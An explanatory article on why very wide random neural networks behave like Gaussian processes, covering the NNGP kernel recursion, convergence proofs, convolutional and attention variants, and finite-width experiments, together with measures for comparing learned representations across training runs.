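# Wide neural networks as Gaussian processes, and whether separate training runs learn the same representations

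## What do "wide network", "Gaussian process" and "representation" mean here?

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if their starting weights differ. The seventeenth unit of one network then has no obvious relation to the seventeenth unit of the other. Researchers have long asked whether such networks still learn to encode their inputs in similar ways.

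The mathematics of very wide networks gives one reason to expect separate training runs to learn the same representations. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a network with random weights and a single hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood kind of random function, as its width goes to infinity. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks, as did concurrent work by Matthews and colleagues. The derivation works because the randomness of individual units averages out in a wide layer, which suggests that wide networks with different random starting weights should have similar internal representations. It is much less clear whether this remains true after training.

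### The network and the run

Take an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image. In a fully connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Unit i of layer l first forms a weighted sum, its pre-activation:

zᵢˡ(x) = bᵢˡ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼˡ aⱼˡ⁻¹(x)

Each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to its weighted sum zᵢˡ(x), which gives its activation, aᵢˡ(x) = φ(zᵢˡ(x)). W denotes the weights, b the biases, and a⁰ the input. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the output is a final weighted sum without φ. The width of layer l is nₗ. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, width means the number of channels, one for each filter.

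Before training, the weights and biases are independent random numbers with mean zero. Each weight has variance σ_w²/nₗ₋₁, where nₗ₋₁ is the width of the layer below, and each bias has variance σ_b². A pre-activation adds up nₗ₋₁ random terms, so if each weight had a fixed variance, the typical size of the sum would grow like the square root of the width. Dividing by nₗ₋₁ makes the variance of the pre-activation σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average squared activation in the layer below, whatever the width. It also makes each weight small in a wide network. In a layer that receives 10,000 inputs, a typical weight is about a hundredth of σ_w.

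Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The computer measures the error on some training examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A run is this whole process carried out from one random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed fixes the initial weights and usually also the order of the examples.

### Random functions

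*Gaussian Processes* (Rasmussen, 2023) builds up the definition of a Gaussian process from a single input. For one input x, a normal distribution with some mean and variance describes the unknown value f(x). For two inputs, the description needs a normal distribution for each value and also their covariance, which measures whether the values tend to rise and fall together. Extending this to any number of inputs gives the definition: f is a Gaussian process if its values at every finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function m(x), usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) determine the process. The kernel gives the covariance of f(x) and f(x′), so it acts as a measure of how similar the two inputs are.

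A kernel makes some functions more likely than others. For example, suppose the mean is zero and k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is Rasmussen's running example. The values of f at the inputs 0, 0.5 and 3 then each have variance 1. The covariance of f(0) and f(0.5) is 0.88, while that of f(0) and f(3) is only 0.01. The difference between f(0) and f(0.5) therefore has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.88, or about 0.24, and a standard deviation just under 0.5. A drop of 2 between those inputs is about four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely, while the same drop between 0 and 3 is only about 1.4. This kernel thus makes functions that change slowly over short distances more likely. If distance is measured in units of 0.1 instead of 1, the covariance of f(0) and f(0.5) is almost zero, and jagged functions become typical.

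This distribution over functions, before any data, is the prior. The posterior is the distribution that remains after one takes the data into account. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, offer a picture of the step from one to the other: draw functions from the prior and reject every one that disagrees with the observations. Nobody needs to do this in practice, because normal distributions allow an exact formula. Let y be the list of targets observed at m training inputs, each with independent noise of variance s². Let K be the m × m matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(u) the list of kernel values between a new input u and the training inputs. With a zero prior mean, f(u) is normal with

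posterior mean = k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance = k(u, u) − k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(u)

where I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is a weighted combination of the observed targets. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for what the observations reveal, and the targets do not enter it at all. Only the positions of the inputs matter. In the example above, one noise-free observation f(0) = 1 raises the mean at 0.5 from 0 to 0.88 and cuts the variance there from 1 to 0.22. At the input 3 it changes almost nothing.

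Lee and colleagues put a kernel derived from a network's architecture into these formulas. The formulas then give the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, whose random weights are conditioned on the data rather than adjusted by gradient descent as in an ordinary network.

### What settles and what stays random

The argument about wide networks depends on the difference between two theorems of probability. Both concern many independent random numbers from the same distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The law of large numbers says that, as more numbers are averaged, the probability that their average lies within any fixed positive distance of μ goes to 1. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers*, calculate this probability for a fair coin. The share of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.66 after 10 flips, 0.96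 after 100 and 0.99999 after 500.

The central limit theorem describes the sum of n independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The sum has standard deviation σ√n, which grows without bound. Subtracting nμ from the sum and dividing by √n gives a value with standard deviation σ for every n. This value stays random as n grows, but its distribution approaches a normal distribution.

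Suppose two people each flip a fair coin a million times. Their shares of heads will both be within about 0.001 of one half, so for most purposes the two shares are equal. If each person instead subtracts the number of tails from the number of heads and divides by 1,000, the square root of a million, one may get 0.8 and the other −1.3. More flips would not bring these two results closer together, as long as the divisor is still the square root of the number of flips.

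Both kinds of quantity occur in a wide layer. The average over units of aᵢ(x)aᵢ(x′), which measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs, settles as the layer widens, so every seed should give nearly the same value. The pre-activation of a unit in the next layer is a sum of many terms with weights of size 1/√n, so its distribution becomes normal and its value still differs from seed to seed. Both results assume that the units are independent. Units in the first hidden layer are independent at initialisation by construction, but deeper layers need a further argument. After training, all the units have adjusted to the same data and to each other, so independence is no longer guaranteed.

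### Representations and how to compare them

The representation of an input in a layer is the vector of that layer's activations. Over a set of m inputs these vectors form a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, the convention that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use in their survey of similarity measures. The layer's kernel is

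K = XXᵀ/n

an m × m matrix whose entries are the inner products of pairs of activation vectors, divided by the width. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, which makes it possible to compare layers of different widths.

Subtracting one network's X from another's would not be a useful comparison, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that a network and a copy of it with its units shuffled would come out as different. Every sensible measure therefore has to ignore some changes of coordinates, and the measures in common use differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

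Matching single units is the strictest approach. It pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other to maximize the average correlation between paired units over the inputs. The order of the units doesn't affect the result. Neither does the offset or positive scale of each unit, because correlation doesn't depend on them. However, a rotation that spreads one unit's signal over several units does count as a difference.

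Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is one of the more permissive measures. It finds a weighted combination of the columns of X and a weighted combination of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the combinations already found, and so on. The score is usually the mean of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the score, even if the map stretches some directions and squashes others. Maithra Raghu and colleagues defended this by arguing that the next layer could undo any such map by changing its own weights, leaving the network's output the same.

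Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps, as CCA does. Such a map can change how a network trains, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. Rotations don't have this effect if the initial weights are normal and independent. A rotated set of weights is then as likely as the original, so training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, which is a problem for comparing wide networks.

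The Procrustes distance allows rotations, in the broad sense that includes reflections and reorderings. It is the error left after the best one:

d(X, Y) = minimum over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. No search is necessary, because d² equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre each representation and scale it to norm 1, after which d² lies between 0 and 2.

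Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, never aligns the units at all and compares the kernels. Subtract from each column of X and Y its mean over the inputs, form the two kernels K and L, and compute

CKA = Σ KₚqLₚq / √(Σ Kₚq² × Σ Lₚq²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs p and q. This is the cosine of the angle between two kernels, or Gram matrices, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotations leave all inner products alone, so CKA ignores them, and it ignores overall scale because scale cancels in the fraction. It does respond when one direction stretches relative to the others. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it carries, so a few directions of large variance can dominate the score.

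These measures can differ even with only four inputs and two units. Suppose network A has the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Network B has the same four points rotated by 45 degrees. Network C has the same activations as A, except that its second unit's activations are ten times as large.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | A and B (turned) | A and C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
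| Unit matching (identical = 1) | order of units, offset and positive scale of each unit | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA, mean correlation (identical = 1) | any invertible linear map, offsets | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, centred and scaled (identical = 0) | rotations, offsets, overall scale | 0 | 0.67 |
| CKA (identical = 1) | rotations, offsets, overall scale | 1 | 0.71 |

Such disagreements also occur outside toy cases. Ding and colleagues note that widely used measures disagree even on whether deep networks that differ only in random initialisation learn similar representations.

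"The same representation" needs a definition before we can ask whether two training runs learn it. Two layers of equal width have equal kernels exactly when a rotation maps one layer's activations onto the other's. Rotating random normal weights doesn't change their distribution, so equal kernels are the most we could reasonably expect from two runs with different seeds. A match between individual units would be a stronger finding.

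The law of large numbers gives a good reason to think that two wide networks that differ only in their random seed will have the same representations, in this sense, if they are untrained or if their hidden layers barely change during training. An average over random initial weights does not establish that the representations still agree after training has substantially changed them.

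## Why does a very wide random network behave like a Gaussian process?

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function of its input, so a distribution over weights defines a distribution over functions. The weights are drawn independently from fixed distributions, but the resulting distribution over functions is usually very hard to write down. It becomes simple when the layers are very wide, and a network with one hidden layer is enough to explain most of why.

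### One hidden layer

Neal came to the question from Bayesian statistics, which requires choosing a prior over functions. A small network makes a poor prior because, as Neal (2022) observes in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the function we want to learn is seldom a sum of three tanh functions (tanh, a common choice of φ, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1). Christopher Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, credits Neal with the argument for letting the number of hidden units go to infinity instead.

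Take a network with n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ aⱼ(x)

Here aⱼ(x) is the activation of hidden unit j. Its output weight vⱼ has mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and the bias b is normal with variance σ_b². The product vⱼaⱼ(x) depends only on unit j's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, which no other unit shares, so the n products are independent and identically distributed. Each has mean zero, because vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of aⱼ(x). Their variances add up to σ_w²E[a(x)²] for every n, where E denotes the average over all draws of the weights. If this total is finite, the sum approaches a normal distribution as n grows, by the central limit theorem, and adding the normal bias keeps it normal.

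A Gaussian process needs joint normality at any finite set of inputs, so take k of them. Unit j now contributes a list of k numbers, vⱼaⱼ(x₁) up to vⱼaⱼ(xₖ). The numbers within one list depend on each other, because they come from the same unit with the same weights. But the lists of different units are still independent and identically distributed, and the central limit theorem has a version for lists. The k outputs therefore become jointly normal, with mean zero and covariance

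K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[a(x)a(x′)]

The argument works for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process with this kernel (Neal's theorem).

The output weights don't have to be normal, because the central limit theorem makes their combined contribution normal in the limit anyway. For example, weights that are plus or minus σ_w/√n with equal probability would give the same limit. The output bias does have to be normal. Hanin (2021) points out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that there is only one output bias, so nothing averages it, and a bias with a fixed non-normal distribution leaves the output non-normal at any width. The distribution of the first-layer weights affects the kernel, because each hidden unit adds up only as many terms as the input has entries, and that number stays fixed as the network widens. The weights must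 also have finite variance. Neal also studied weights with infinite variance, which give a different kind of limit.

The nonlinearity φ determines how smooth the random functions are. Neal notes that a smooth φ gives smooth functions, and the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs falls below 1 in proportion to the squared distance between them. With a step function for φ, the drop is proportional to the distance itself, and the functions are as jagged as a Brownian path. Williams derived the kernel in closed form for two smooth choices of φ, the error function and a Gaussian.

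Networks usually have several outputs, which all use the same hidden units. Neal's thesis called the outputs independent because the weights into them are independent, but Hanin points out that they are dependent at finite width. If the hidden activations are large in one random draw, every output of that network tends to be large in magnitude, whatever its sign. The outputs are uncorrelated, though, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent, so Neal's statement becomes true in the infinite-width limit. The error therefore doesn't affect the result for one hidden layer, but with more layers the dependence at finite width makes a full proof difficult.

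### Adding layers

The same argument applies at every layer of a deeper network, since each pre-activation is the same kind of sum as the output discussed above. Lee and colleagues let the width of the first layer go to infinity, then that of the second, and so on. When they reach a layer, the units below it are already independent copies of one Gaussian process, so their activations are independent and identically distributed, and the central limit theorem applies again.

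The kernel changes from layer to layer. Write Kˡ(x, x′) for the covariance of a unit's pre-activations in layer l at the two inputs. If the first-layer weights are normal, the first layer is exactly Gaussian at any width, with

K¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/n₀

where n₀ is the number of entries in the input. Every later layer follows the recursion

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

in which z and z′ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). Those three numbers are all that the new layer needs from the old one. No random draw remains anywhere in the calculation, so the kernel of an infinitely wide network follows from φ, the two variances and the depth, without anyone building the network. For some choices of φ the average has a formula. For the others it is an integral over two variables, which a computer can tabulate in advance.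 The Gaussian process with the output layer's kernel is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul used the recursion in 2009, before the theorem was proved, to build kernels that imitate deep networks. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, think Cho and Saul's derivation was invalid, even though the recursion was correct, because it fed the output of a feature map back into the same map, which in general accepts inputs of a different dimension. Physicists had also reached the same equations by approximating how signals travel through random networks. But there was still no proof that real networks approach the behavior these equations describe as they widen.

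### The ReLU case worked through

For the ReLU the average has a closed form, which Cho and Saul found. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation of z and z′, that is,

cos θ = Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′) / √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′))

Then

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

Because the formula uses an arccosine to get θ, people call this the arccosine kernel.

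Set σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. For a single input θ is 0, the last bracket equals π, and the variance passes through the layer unchanged. (The ReLU throws away half of the average square, and the factor of 2 restores it.) For two inputs of equal norm only the correlation c changes, and the formula shrinks to

new c = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, with cos θ = old c

Start with two orthogonal inputs, so that c = 0 and θ is a right angle. The first hidden layer gives 1/π, or 0.318. One can check this without the formula. Two independent standard normal numbers each have an average of 0.399 after the ReLU. Because they are independent, the average of their product is 0.399², or 0.159, and multiplying by σ_w² = 2 gives 0.318. Feeding 0.318 back into the formula gives the next value, and so on:

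| Hidden layers passed | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.605 | 53° |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° |

The hand calculation also explains why the correlation rises. The ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the activations for any input have a positive average, and even two inputs with nothing in common share that average. Each further layer increases the overlap. After a hundred layers the correlation exceeds 0.99, and the network's random function barely distinguishes the two inputs.

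### What depth does to the kernel

The ReLU network loses the difference between inputs slowly. Expanding the formula for a small angle θ shows that one layer reduces the angle by about θ²/(3π), so the angle after l layers is roughly 3π/l. Most settings of the two variances lead to a much faster, exponential approach to the limit, and tanh networks have two possible kinds of limit. Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) mapped these regimes, and Lee and colleagues later connected them to the NNGP kernel.

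Follow two inputs that are already very similar, so that a unit has pre-activation z for one and z + δ for the other, with δ small. After the nonlinearity they differ by about φ′(z)δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. In the next layer the biases cancel from the difference, and its variance is the old variance of δ times

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and small differences between inputs die out layer by layer. At each layer, both inputs receive the same biases, which come to dominate, so Kˡ(x, x′) approaches the same constant q\* for every pair of inputs. When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and small differences grow. Each input keeps the variance q\*, but the covariance of any two different inputs approaches q\*c\*, with c\* below 1, whether the inputs are almost identical or unrelated.

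For tanh the slope is never more than 1, so a network with σ_w² below 1 is always ordered. Larger weights push the network towards chaos. Larger biases push it back towards order because they move the units to the ends of the curve, where the slope is near zero.

In both phases, the kernel of a very deep network hardly depends on the inputs, which makes it useless for prediction. The kernel converges to its limit exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on σ_w² and σ_b². Convergence is much slower on the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1. Schoenholz and colleagues could train much deeper networks when they set the initial weights on this boundary, and Lee and colleagues found that their Gaussian processes also predicted best near it.

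The ReLU has slope 1 for half of all pre-activations and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2. Choosing σ_w² = 2 therefore gives χ = 1, exactly on the boundary, which is why the angle in the example shrinks so gradually. With a larger σ_w², the variance grows without bound from layer to layer, but the correlation between every pair of inputs still goes to 1, so ReLU networks have no chaotic phase like that of tanh networks.

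### The gap in the simple induction

Taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time is convenient because each layer then receives inputs that are already exactly Gaussian. But it is unrealistic, since it involves a network whose first layer is infinitely wide while its second still has, say, 100 units. In practice the layers have similar widths, so it would be useful to know what happens when they all grow together.

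At finite width the units of the second layer depend on each other, for the reason that tripped up Neal: they share the first layer. The ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no bias and n units per layer makes it possible to calculate how much. Take one input with K¹(x, x) = 1. Once the first layer's activations are fixed, each second-layer pre-activation is normal, with variance

V = (2/n) Σⱼ aⱼ(x)²

and V is the same number for all units of the second layer. Over draws of the first layer it has mean 1 and variance 5/n. With 100 units its standard deviation is 0.22, so in one network every second-layer unit may have a variance of 1.2 and in another 0.8.

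The effect is small for any two units but not for the whole layer. If the second layer's units were independent standard normals, the average of their squared pre-activations would have variance 2/n. The actual variance is about 7/n, and most of that comes from the shared V. So the dependence isn't negligible compared with the units' own randomness at any width, but the result still holds because both contributions to the variance shrink as 1/n.

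Matthews and colleagues describe the same gap differently. The induction step, a lemma they attribute to Hazan and Jaakkola, assumes that the layer below is exactly normal. At finite width that layer is only approximately normal, and the approximation improves while the next layer is also getting wider. The rate of improvement could in principle change the distribution in later layers, so someone has to prove that it doesn't.

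### Letting all layers grow together

Their proof starts by reducing the problem to single numbers. Choose finitely many inputs and units in some layer, choose fixed coefficients, and let T be the weighted sum of the corresponding pre-activations, with the biases left out for now. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, it is enough to show that every such T becomes normal with the right variance. Then T can be rearranged so that everything passing through unit j of the layer below is in one term Xⱼ:

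T = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/√n

The terms are not independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. They are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the units leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds because the terms are independent and identically distributed once one fixes the activations two layers down. Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher proved a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables in 1958, and Matthews and colleagues adapt it to networks whose width and distribution change together. It has three conditions:

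- E[X₁X₂] = 0
- E[X₁²X₂²] approaches σ⁴, where σ² is the limiting variance of a single term
- E[|X₁|³] grows more slowly than √n

The first condition holds because each term contains its own independent weights with mean zero. The second is more important because it rules out a shared variance that stays random. For example, if a coin flip sets the variance of every term in a network to either 0.5 or 1.5, the sum is close to normal for either result. Over many networks, however, its distribution is a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal curve, which is not normal. The average variance is 1, so the condition requires E[X₁²X₂²] to be 1, but it is 1.25. In the ReLU example, the terms that feed the third layer have E[X₁²X₂²] = 1 + 5/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

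The third condition excludes terms that are occasionally enormous. To secure it, and to make the averages in the second condition converge, Matthews and colleagues assume that φ is continuous and has a linear envelope. That is, there are constants c and m such that

|φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for every u

The ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common nonlinearities satisfy this envelope condition, but an exponential does not. To show why the condition matters, they construct a nonlinearity that turns a normal variable into a Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so averaging over more units would not make the next layer Gaussian. Given the envelope, they work upwards from the input and show that the average eighth power of a pre-activation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the width. This is a stronger bound than the theorem needs. Finally, they add the normal biases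 back in.

The result holds for any fixed number of hidden layers with normally distributed weights, provided every layer's width strictly increases along the sequence of networks. The layers can grow at very different rates. For example, if three successive layers have n, n² and n³ units, the limit is the same Gaussian process that the layer-by-layer argument gave. An earlier version of the paper required particular growth rates and the ReLU activation.

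### A shorter route through the layer kernels

Lee and colleagues give a second derivation in an appendix, and I think most readers would find it more illuminating than the first when the weights are normally distributed. It follows each layer's second-moment matrix Sˡ over a fixed finite set of inputs. This matrix is the same layer kernel used to compare representations.

Given Sˡ⁻¹, each pre-activation in layer l is a sum of normal weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly normal, with covariance σ_b² + σ_w²Sˡ⁻¹(x, x′), and the layer's units are independent of each other. This holds at any width, without the central limit theorem.

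A random network is therefore a chain of matrices. The inputs fix S⁰, the distribution of S¹ depends only on S⁰, that of S² only on S¹, and so on up to the last hidden layer, whose matrix sets the covariance of the output. These matrices account for all the dependence between units described above. Given Sˡ⁻¹, the matrix Sˡ is an average over nₗ independent units, so its variance shrinks as 1/nₗ, and its mean is the E[φ(z)φ(z′)] of the recursion. That mean changes continuously with Sˡ⁻¹, so if one matrix is close to its limiting value, the next one is too. Because the number of layers is fixed, all the matrices converge to their limits as the widths grow. The output is normal given the last matrix, so its distribution becomes normal as that matrix converges to a constant. Lee and colleagues remark that this derivation doesn't depend on the order in which the widths go to infinity.

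Hanin builds a full proof on the same idea and drops the assumption of normal weights. The weights need only have mean zero, the usual variance and finite higher moments. The pre-activations are then only approximately normal given the layer below, so the proof needs the central limit theorem again, and the main work is to show that the law of large numbers still holds for averages over weakly dependent units. Hanin finds the one-layer-at-a-time limit somewhat unnatural and thinks the exchangeability argument adds restrictions that the problem doesn't require, such as the linear envelope. Hanin's theorem requires only that the slope of φ grow no faster than some polynomial, so it covers φ(u) = u³.

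### From finite sets of inputs to whole functions

Matthews and colleagues prove convergence in distribution on countable sets of inputs, meaning sets whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For these sets, it is enough to check every finite subset. The result covers any dataset and any comparison of representations over a dataset, but not properties such as continuity or the function's largest value on an interval, which depend on uncountably many inputs at once.

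Convergence at each finite set of inputs does not imply convergence of the whole random function, as Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) point out in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. For example, consider a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a random place. As n grows, the probability that the function is zero at every input in a given finite set approaches 1, but its maximum is always 1.

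In *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021), Bracale and colleagues proved that networks with normal weights converge as continuous random functions when all layers grow together. Hanin proved this kind of convergence for the wider class of weights, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. In both cases, a spike like the one above cannot survive in the limit.

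### Convolutional, recurrent and attention networks

Fully connected networks are the easiest case because every weight is used once. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so the activations of one channel at different positions depend on each other however wide the network is. Different channels have separate filters, so *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak et al., 2018) and *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso, Aitchison and Rasmussen, 2018) let the number of channels go to infinity while the image size stays fixed. The recursion has the same form, but in general it has to track covariances between positions as well as between images.

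Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step, using the same weight matrix at every step. The induction above doesn't apply to them because it relied on fresh weights in each layer. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs I* (2019) proves a theorem that covers them, along with any other architecture that can be written as a sequence of matrix multiplications and coordinatewise nonlinearities, provided the weights are normally distributed and the nonlinearities don't grow too fast. Pre-activations at different steps still become jointly normal, but they are correlated because they share a matrix. Wiederhold and colleagues list later work that derives similar kernels for networks on graphs.

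Attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind current language models, need infinitely many heads as well as infinite width to behave like a Gaussian process. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions in a sequence and uses the scores to mix information between positions. Hron and colleagues showed in *Infinite attention* (2020) that the limit is not Gaussian with a single head, even an infinitely wide one. Under the usual scaling, the scores stay random and all the head's outputs share them, much as the units in the coin-flip example shared a variance. As the number of heads goes to infinity, averaging over them removes this shared randomness, so the limit is a Gaussian process.

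## How wide must a network be for the limit to describe it?

The limit theorem describes what happens as networks get ever wider, so it isn't enough to determine whether a particular network with 50 or 5,000 units per layer is close to its Gaussian process. In 2018 researchers mostly had to find this out by experiment, and most of the theorems about how quickly networks approach the limit as width increases came later.

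### Random networks against their Gaussian process

Matthews and colleagues picked ten random inputs with four entries each, drew 2,000 random ReLU networks and recorded each network's ten outputs. They also drew 2,000 lists of ten values from the corresponding Gaussian process. If the limit describes these networks well, the two collections should look like samples from the same distribution.

They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take some function h of a list of ten values, average it over the networks, average it over the draws from the process, and subtract. The MMD is the largest difference that any h can produce, as long as h is not too large or too jagged. A kernel κ makes that condition precise. It compares two lists of outputs and has nothing to do with the network's own kernel. It also removes the need to search over h, because

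MMD² = E[κ(u, u′)] + E[κ(v, v′)] − 2E[κ(u, v)]

where u and u′ are the outputs of two independent networks, and v and v′ are two independent draws from the process. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

At every depth tested, the MMD fell as the networks widened, and at any given width it was larger for deeper networks. Networks with layers of unequal width (50, 100 and 150 units, in increasing or decreasing order) also approached the Gaussian process, as the theorem predicts.

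A small MMD means that the two priors are similar, but predictions also depend on data. Matthews and colleagues therefore conditioned both models on six small datasets, using Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 units each. The network's posterior has no exact formula, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the posterior. On one dataset of 100 points, this took 44 hours on ten processor cores, compared with a few seconds for the Gaussian process.

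| Dataset | Training points | Input dimension | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression | 3 | 1 | very close |
| Small XOR | 4 | 2 | very close |
| Outputs of a random network | 10 | 4 | close |
| Snelson (a regression benchmark) | 100 | 1 | very close |
| Smooth XOR | 100 | 2 | close |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 100 | 6 | poor |

The XOR datasets have targets that flip when either input changes sign. On the small one, the posterior means of the finite network and the Gaussian process differed by 0.064 on average. The yacht task is to predict the drag on a hull from six measurements, and the finite network gave clearly better predictions on the held-out hulls. It did so even though Matthews and colleagues had chosen the weight, bias and noise variances for the three larger datasets to suit the Gaussian process, then used the same values for both models.

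The yacht data also have the most input dimensions of the six datasets. Fifty units were enough for five easy problems, but this is weak evidence about the width needed for images or text, where inputs have thousands of dimensions.

### Trained networks and their accuracy

Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with ordinary trained networks on two much larger datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, each in ten classes. They treated classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, so that the formula for the posterior mean applied directly. They trained the fully connected networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. With ReLU units, the best models had these test accuracies, in percent:

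| Training images | Trained network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 77.86 | 77.35 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52 | 92.79 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64 | 98.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25 | 36.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.45 | 47.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13 | 55.66 |

The Gaussian process did slightly worse on the smallest MNIST sets and better on every CIFAR-10 set. This surprised people who thought networks succeed by learning representations, since the Gaussian process uses a fixed kernel. Test images with higher posterior variance also had larger errors on average.

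Lee and colleagues also found that as trained networks get wider, the test accuracy and mean squared error of the best network at each width move towards those of the best Gaussian process. They did not compare hidden representations. Two models can also have the same accuracy, such as 55%, and misclassify different images.

The table also does not compare each network with its own limit, because Lee and colleagues tuned the two kinds of model separately. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best network had three hidden layers of 5,000 units and a weight variance σ_w² of 0.53. The best Gaussian process also had three hidden layers, but its σ_w² was 3.31. The theory guarantees that Bayesian networks converge to the matching process but, as Lee and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee this for networks trained by gradient descent.

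### Matching each network with its own limit

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). They fixed the architecture and the initial variances, trained the finite network with a small learning rate and no regularisation, and computed the predictions of the same network at infinite width. For the infinite-width predictions they used both the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to Bayesian conditioning, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs, the NTK is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK stays constant during training and determines what gradient descent learns.

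Their convolutional networks came in two versions. One flattens the final activations into a long list before the output layer. The other averages each channel over all image positions, which is called global average pooling. The CIFAR-10 test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Architecture | Finite network | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 2,048 units | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
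| Convolutional, flattened, 8 layers of 512 channels | 56.7 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, pooled, 8 layers of 512 channels | 80.3 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The fully connected network scored more than ten points below its kernels, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different seeds closed the gap. Each network starts as a random function, and some of that randomness survives training. The kernel predictions use the mean over all seeds, so they don't have this error. So at a width of 2,048, the outputs of separate runs still differed enough to lower each one's score by about ten points. More width would not remove all of this difference, because the output stays random even in the limit.

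The pooled convolutional network beat both of its kernels, and averaging over seeds increased its lead. Careful preprocessing of the images narrowed the gap, with the finite network scoring 84.9% and the NNGP kernel 83.5%. A likely reason for the network's advantage is that a fixed kernel cannot adapt its measure of similarity to the task.

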